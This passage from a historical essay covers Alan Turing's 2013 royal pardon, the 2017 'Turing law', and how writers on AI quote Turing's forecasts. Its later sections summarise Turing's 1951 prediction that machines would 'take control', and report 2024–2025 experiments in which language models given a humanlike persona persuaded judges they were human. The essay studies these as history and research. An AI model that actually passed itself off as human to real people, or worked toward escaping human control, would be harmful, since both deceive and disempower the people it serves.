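No speaker named Hodges or his biography when the Lords debated the bill on 19 July 2013, according to the full transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2013). Several explained how they had learned about Turing. Sharkey had studied mathematics at Manchester in the 1960s under Robin Gandy, Turing's closest friend and only doctoral student, and knew the story long before Hodges wrote it. Baroness Trumpington had worked at Bletchley Park and once delivered a paper to Turing. Lord Lea recalled, more than fifty years later, a campaign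 at Cambridge for Turing's "rehabilitation" between 1957 and 1961. If his memory is accurate, some students were discussing the case before Hodges had heard of Turing.

Baroness Warwick came closest to mentioning the biography when she cited Whitemore's play *Breaking the Code* for the "poignancy and horror" of Turing's life. She had learned about the universal machine from a mathematics teacher at school, and only later found out that Turing had worked at Bletchley Park. She realised how much his work there had mattered later still, when her husband, a mathematician and engineer, took up the subject. Lord Rees, the astronomer, mentioned "best-selling books" without giving a title.

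Hodges's help to Blunt may also have contributed to the government's reply in the debate. Lord Ahmad, who gave it, seems to have drawn on Blunt's speech of the year before. Both ministers introduced Turing's biology with the phrase "In what were to prove", described it as concerning "growth and form in biology", and recalled that Turing had expected a royal commission to legalise homosexuality. The biography's part in the debate is therefore inferred from retellings like Whitemore's and from Ahmad's apparent borrowing from Blunt, while the bill's sponsor owed his knowledge to Gandy.

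Computing was much more prominent in this debate than in Brown's statement. Warwick called information technology and artificial intelligence "one of the jewels in the crown of UK research", and cited Turing to argue for public funding of research with no immediate purpose. Rees said the codebreaking made Turing "a specifically British hero", while students everywhere knew his science. He listed artificial intelligence among the contributions whose impact had grown as computers spread, and thought a formal pardon would repair Britain's reputation abroad, where few people had heard Brown's apology. Ahmad credited Turing with talking about artificial intelligence when many found the idea inconceivable, and noted that no machine had yet won the annual contests based on the Turing test.

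The peers still relied mostly on Turing's war work to explain why Britain owed him a pardon, and some of their facts were wrong. Trumpington credited him with inventing Colossus, the error that Haigh complained about a year later. Rees said that the petition with 37,000 signatures had "triggered" Brown's apology, but Jones started that petition two years after the apology.

Ahmad then conceded the main point, saying the government would leave Parliament free to decide. He added that the bill would go quickly to the Commons if nobody tabled an amendment. The Lords passed it in October.

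### The royal pardon and Hodges's objection

The Queen pardoned Turing under the royal prerogative of mercy on 24 December 2013, at the request of Chris Grayling, the Justice Secretary, so the Commons never had to decide whether to pardon him. Spear's' *Why we shouldn't have pardoned Alan Turing* describes this as cutting short the need for an Act. The government's announcement, *Royal pardon for WW2 code-breaker Dr Alan Turing*, explains that a pardon normally requires that the person be innocent and that someone with an interest, such as a relative, ask for it. Turing's pardon met neither requirement, "reflecting the exceptional nature of Alan Turing's achievements". Grayling put the codebreaking first and added a "legacy to science", and David Cameron, the Prime Minister, mentioned that people often called Turing the father of modern computing, but neither mentioned artificial intelligence.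 The pardon itself refers only to "circumstances humbly represented to us".

Hodges had been sceptical for some time. In his 2012 centenary article he noted the "agitation for some sort of posthumous adjustment" and replied that Turing's conviction was "an immutable historical fact", as much a part of its period as Roger Bannister's running or the crashes of the Comet airliner. In the interview that July he said that too many people wanted "to rescue this great scientist" when the issue was human rights in general, which was how he had seen it since 1973.

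Hodges objected more sharply when the pardon came. In *Alan Turing Granted Royal Pardon*, Highfield quotes his comments to the Guardian. Hodges accepted that the campaigners meant well but saw no good legal principle in the pardon, which he said suggested that "a sufficiently valuable individual should be above the law". He said it mattered far more that gay rights movements had changed the law for everybody in the thirty years "since I brought the story to public attention". He asked instead for the release of files on Turing's secret work for GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, because the loss of Turing's security clearance and the state's surveillance of him might have been crucial in the last two years of his life.

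Others, including Graham-Cumming, had reached the same objection independently. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Tis' the season of pardons* repeated a criticism its author had first made in 2012, that Turing was no more deserving than any other victim of the law. A letter in The Guardian's *Misgivings over the pardon of Alan Turing* (2013) called Hodges "absolutely right", but mainly for a different reason, McNally's argument that the conviction had been legally sound.

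Two of the campaigners, Rees and Sharkey, agreed that a measure for all the convicted men would have been better, but defended the pardon as a symbol and a first step. The lawyer Graham Zellick had written that the past should be left to "speak of the misuse of the criminal sanction". Another campaigner, Baroness Hayter, answered that when today's lawmakers acknowledge an old injustice, they give hope to people suffering from prejudice now.

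On principle, Hodges had the better case. The government itself justified the pardon by Turing's achievements, so Hodges was not reading that justification into it. The precedent Blunt feared also proved awkward. In response to a later parliamentary question about pardons for people convicted under the Witchcraft Acts, the Ministry of Justice conceded that Turing's pardon "did not meet these requirements", as Parallel Parliament records.

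### The 2017 law

The campaigners were right about tactics, however, because Turing's fame drew signatures that the general principle had not. A rival petition on the UK Parliament website, for a pardon for everyone convicted, collected 279 signatures in six months. Its argument was that pardoning Turing alone would slight the others. In 2015, after Turing's pardon, his family delivered a petition to Downing Street for the other 49,000 men to be pardoned too. Cowburn reported that it had over half a million signatures.

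Downing Street said at first that it had no plans to change its policy. In October 2016 the government announced it would support an amendment to what became the Policing and Crime Act 2017, whose pardon provisions are known as the Alan Turing law. The Act applies in England and Wales. It automatically pardons men who have died if the other person consented and was at least 16, and the act would not be an offence today. A living man is pardoned only if he applies to the Home Office for a disregard and gets one.

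John Nicolson, a Scottish National Party MP, had wanted to go further, with a bill that would have automatically pardoned the living as well (The Secret Barrister, 2016, *Why did the government block the SNP's Alan Turing Bill*). Sam Gyimah, a justice minister, blocked it by speaking until time for the debate ran out. He argued that without individual checks, some men might claim a pardon for acts that were still crimes. Blunt had made essentially the same argument about old records, but Gyimah applied it only to living applicants.

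The 2017 Act largely meets Hodges's complaint that the state had put a valuable man above the law, because it also pardons men who were not famous. Some inequality remains, since living men have to apply. The Act does not address his earlier point about history. A pardon leaves the conviction standing, and some of the people it was meant to help found the idea insulting. George Montague, an elderly man with such a conviction, said that he would not accept one. Petitioners on the UK Parliament website later objected that a pardon implies an offence that needs forgiving. They wanted a statement that Turing and the others should never have been convicted. The Act also does not require GCHQ to release anything about Turing's work in the Cold War.

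## How writers on AI cite Turing's predictions

Hodges's biography could have influenced writing about AI by supplying quotations from Turing. Writers on AI mostly quote four of his forecasts, from 1947, 1949, 1950 and 1951. Books in print before the biography appeared in 1983 already contained the last two. The 1949 remark was in old issues of a newspaper and the 1947 lecture was unpublished, so readers most needed Hodges for these two.

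### A machine that learns from experience

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the ACE, the computer he was designing. He said it would probably be easy to write instructions that let the ACE beat an average chess player, but he attached little importance to winning that way. He wanted "a machine that can learn from experience." It would start with tables of instructions that could modify themselves when there was good reason. After a while the instructions might have changed "out of all recognition," with the machine still doing worthwhile calculations. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more alone, and he thought people would have to call it intelligent.

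The sentence sets a goal for research and gives no date. Turing immediately added that self-altering instructions did "not get us very far", and he thought the main obstacle was memory. He put the brain's capacity at about ten thousand million binary digits and hoped that a few million would allow real progress in a limited field such as chess. The ACE was to have about 200,000, which he compared to the memory of a minnow. In the same lecture, he predicted more plainly that computers would take over the work of the "masters" who programmed them, unless the masters protected themselves with "well chosen gibberish".

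*The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) prints the lecture from Turing's typescript at King's College, Cambridge, and dates its first publication to 1986. Hodges had already quoted long passages from the typescript, so for three years his biography was probably the easiest place to read Turing's argument. The lecture remained hard to get after 1986. Hodges complains in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers* that the volumes of the *Collected Works*, which began to appear in 1992, cost over $100 each and that "even libraries could not afford them". Copeland's paperback solved that problem, though Hodges calls its selection and commentary controversial. Almost everything Turing wrote is now online as well.

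In March 2025 the ACM gave the Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the announcement, Jeff Dean of Google quoted Turing's sentence about learning from experience and said that Barto and Sutton had answered Turing's challenge. Dean mentioned a 1947 lecture but no edition. The words were available in several places by then, and nothing in the announcement suggests that he took them from Hodges's biography.

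### The remark on the banknote

In June 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued against thinking machines in a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Turing replied in *The Times* that research at Manchester would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself. Hodges points out in *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook on his website, that this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose and that Turing's colleagues would not have said it.

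In the same article, dated 11 June 1949, Turing called the Manchester computer "only a foretaste of what is to come" and said it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities. He saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field that the human intellect normally covers and "eventually compete on equal terms".

The Bank of England chose Turing for its £50 note in 2019, when its governor, Mark Carney, called him the father of computer science and artificial intelligence. The note carries the "foretaste" sentence, which the Bank credits to the interview in *The Times*, with the date. The Bank later corrected its account of where Turing's signature on the note came from, but it did not change the credit for the quotation. The first announcement said that the signature came from a visitors' book at Bletchley Park. *The new £50 note unveiled* says that the book came from the house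 of Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician, and is on display at Bletchley Park.

Neither announcement mentions Hodges, but he quoted the interview in 1983, when few people would have looked through *The Times* for 1949 without a reason, so he is the most likely link between the newspaper and later writers. The banknote leaves out the rest of what Turing said, so a reader cannot tell that Turing meant one computer in Manchester or that he expected machines to compete with people.

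### Machines that take control

Turing made his most alarming forecast at the end of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). Assuming "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were possible, he wrote that they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its machines because it feared they would overtake humans.

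Turing gave no date, and he did not say how the machines would take control or whether they would be hostile. Earlier in the same lecture, he had claimed that people could build machines that closely simulate the human mind, so the words "for the sake of argument" don't mean that he doubted the premise.

Most of the lecture is about teaching. The machine would keep an indexed list of everything said to it and every move it had made in games. Before each choice it would look up similar situations, check what it had done and how that turned out, and at first follow the majority of the precedents. A schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A tape of random digits would also affect the machine's choices, so its experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. This is much closer to reinforcement learning than the 1947 sentence Dean quoted.

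Turing gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. His mother printed it in her 1959 memoir, with some errors that Copeland later corrected, so anyone who found her book could read the forecast 24 years before Hodges's biography. Copeland made it much easier to find in 2004. He called the prediction "hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff", but granted that it showed how well Turing understood the potential of the universal machine when the only computers were tiny.

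Researchers who worry about AI now take Turing's forecast seriously. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discusses Turing's 1951 warnings in *Human Compatible* (2019), and his notes refer readers to the typescripts in the online Turing archive. A writer who works from those typescripts does not need Hodges's biography. Hodges himself linked the forecast to concerns about AI in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, on his website. In a passage from about 2008, he wrote that if Turing was right, machines would go on to surpass human abilities, and that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early organisation concerned with the risks, treated this as an urgent challenge. He thought Nick Bostrom's article on superintelligence gave essentially Turing's argument of 1950 "without worrying so much about the objections".

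### Authors who rely on Hodges

Some authors openly acknowledge relying on the biography, but they use it for other things. In *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012), Cooper, a mathematician at Leeds, thanks Hodges for making it possible to trace how closely Turing's life and work were connected. He cites the biography by page for a schoolboy letter about experiments, a recollection by Turing's brother, and the letter Turing wrote in about 1932 to the mother of his dead friend Christopher Morcom. He also adopts Hodges's judgement that a more conventional researcher would have read Alonzo Church's work first and might never have thought of the Turing machine.

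In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Aaronson builds an argument on material from Hodges. As a teenager, he had admired Turing as the man who showed that mind and world were nothing more than computation. The letters in Hodges's biography, along with Turing's lectures, persuaded him that Turing's views were more complicated. In March 1954 Turing sent his friend Robin Gandy a postcard that read "Science is a Differential Equation. Religion is a Boundary Condition." Aaronson develops this into a theory, looking for human freedom in the universe's starting conditions instead of its laws.

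In a BBC talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing conceded that a computer could imitate the brain only if calculation could in principle predict the brain's behaviour, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied. Aaronson quotes this from an anthology by Stuart Shieber rather than from Hodges. Hodges then pointed out to Aaronson privately that Turing had been more confident a year earlier.

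Aaronson and Cooper needed Hodges for letters and memories he had collected. Turing's predictions were public statements, so once the texts were in print or online, writers could quote them without reading a biography.

### The forecast for the year 2000

Readers could find Turing's most famous forecast without Hodges. It is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which Turing published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950 and which Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The computers would need about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. He also expected that by the end of the century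 people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

The judge questions both the machine and the person before choosing between them. If the judge is right at most 70% of the time, the machine deceives the judge in at least 30% of games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would deceive the judge in half of them, because the judge could only guess. Judges would do at most 20 percentage points better than guessing against the machine Turing predicted.

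Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, came close to this design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two simultaneous text conversations, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes chose which they thought was human. They instructed some of the models to adopt a humanlike persona, and included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program, for comparison.

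| Program | Judges chose it as the human | Judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | 79% |

The first three results meet Turing's figure of 30%. GPT-4.5 met it even without a persona, though judges still did clearly better than chance. With the persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, well above chance, which means they could detect a difference between the program and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa, at 56%, came closer to being indistinguishable from a person. ELIZA, which uses prepared scripts, finished only seven points short of Turing's figure, so 30% is not a very demanding level.

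An experiment that Jones and Bergen reported in 2024 shows why percentages from different designs are hard to compare. Each judge talked to a single partner and said whether it was human. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for human 67% of the time. The 54% is close to LLaMa's 56%, but with only one partner the score depends on how readily judges say "human". A judge who always said "human" would give every machine 100%. If judges had met GPT-4 and real people equally often, they would have been right 56.5% of the time, the average of 46% for GPT-4 and 67% for people, and wrong 43.5% of the time. This error rate is closer to Turing's measure, so it is the better figure to compare with his 30%.

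Turing also predicted a date and a computer size, and he was wrong about both. No program played this well in 2000. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take more than 6,000 times the storage Turing thought sufficient.

Turing's 1950 forecast was about five minutes of questioning by an average judge, a much easier trial than a long interrogation by an expert. In a BBC discussion of January 1952, Newman asked when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered that it would take at least a hundred years. The 2025 result therefore supports the 1950 forecast but is little evidence about the 1952 one.

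### Forecast, test or thought experiment

In a defence of the Turing test published in November 2025, Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass it but thinks Turing was presenting a thought experiment. Part of his evidence is that Turing spends a little over three pages of his paper on the game, six on digital computers, and more than eighteen on objections and on machines that learn. Turing also changes the game repeatedly. In 1995 the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticised this as poor experimental design, and Gonçalves replies that Turing was adapting an illustration to suit particular opponents. Turing had accepted chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949, when Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi insisted on language. Jefferson had also argued that sex hormones shape behaviour in a way no mechanical animal could match. Gonçalves reads the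 paper's opening game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, as Turing's answer to Jefferson.

Hodges also calls the test a thought experiment, but in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook he treats the man-woman game as a bad analogy. A man who wins the game has not become a woman, whereas Turing wanted to say that a machine that successfully imitates intelligence is intelligent. Gonçalves better explains why Turing included the game, but Hodges's objection to its logic is still valid.

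Gonçalves himself quotes a passage that poses a difficulty for his interpretation. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his own view would come from waiting for the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a learning machine that can answer unrestricted questions as a person would. This seems strained, because Turing had specified a time limit, an error rate and a kind of judge, which are details of a trial. But he never said how many judges there should be or how to choose them, and his replies to the objections don't depend on anyone holding the trial. The most natural reading is that Turing predicted the result of an experiment he thought people could do, in a paper that uses the game mainly for argument.

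Gonçalves blames Weizenbaum for the practical contests that followed. The best known was the Loebner Prize, which began in the early 1990s and whose first three awards went to a program called PC Therapist. In 1995 Minsky asked its founder, Hugh Loebner, to "revoke his stupid prize". Gonçalves argues that Turing's test excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass it, so programs like PC Therapist don't qualify. If he is right, the same objection applies to the 2025 experiment, in which an instruction to adopt a persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. But Turing wrote in his forecast of programming computers "to make them play the imitation game", which is hard to reconcile with such a rule.

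### How the quotations go wrong

To support this rule, Gonçalves quotes Turing's warning against "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. He cites "Can Digital Computers Think?", but Copeland's edition shows that the words come from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The mistake is easy to make because both talks date from 1951. It matters here because the actual source does not mention the imitation game. Turing was warning against rigging the machine's education by choosing experiences that would automatically give it a structure planned beforehand.

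A more common error is to treat Turing's 1950 prediction as the pass mark for his test. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges, and said that the test required 30%. The 30% figure comes from Turing's prediction of how well computers would play the imitation game by about 2000. When he introduced the game, he asked instead whether the judge would be wrong as often when a machine took part as when the players were a man and a woman.

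Writers also find predictions where Turing only asked a question. In 1950 he compared the mind to an atomic pile, in which a reaction keeps growing once there is enough material, and asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" in the same way. Gonçalves credits him with conjecturing that machine learning improves markedly once data and computing power pass certain amounts. Hodges thinks the passage is about machine intelligence taking off by itself once it reaches a critical mass. The comparison could be developed in either way, but Turing predicted neither. Hodges also writes on his website that Turing thought 10¹⁰ bits of storage would be enough, ten times the figure in the forecast. Hodges may have been thinking of the 1947 lecture, where Turing gives that figure as his estimate for the human brain.

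Other popular quotations are not by Turing. According to one, a computer would deserve to be called intelligent if it could deceive a human into believing that it was human. This sentence isn't in the 1950 paper, though it sounds like a summary of it. Another, about how the people "no one imagines anything of" do the things that no one can imagine, comes from *The Imitation Game*. The screenwriter, Graham Moore, made it up, and in the film Christopher Morcom is the first to say it, to Turing at school. Posters and collections of quotations now credit it to Turing. Because the film names Hodges's biography as its source, people could easily suppose that Hodges had found the line in a letter.
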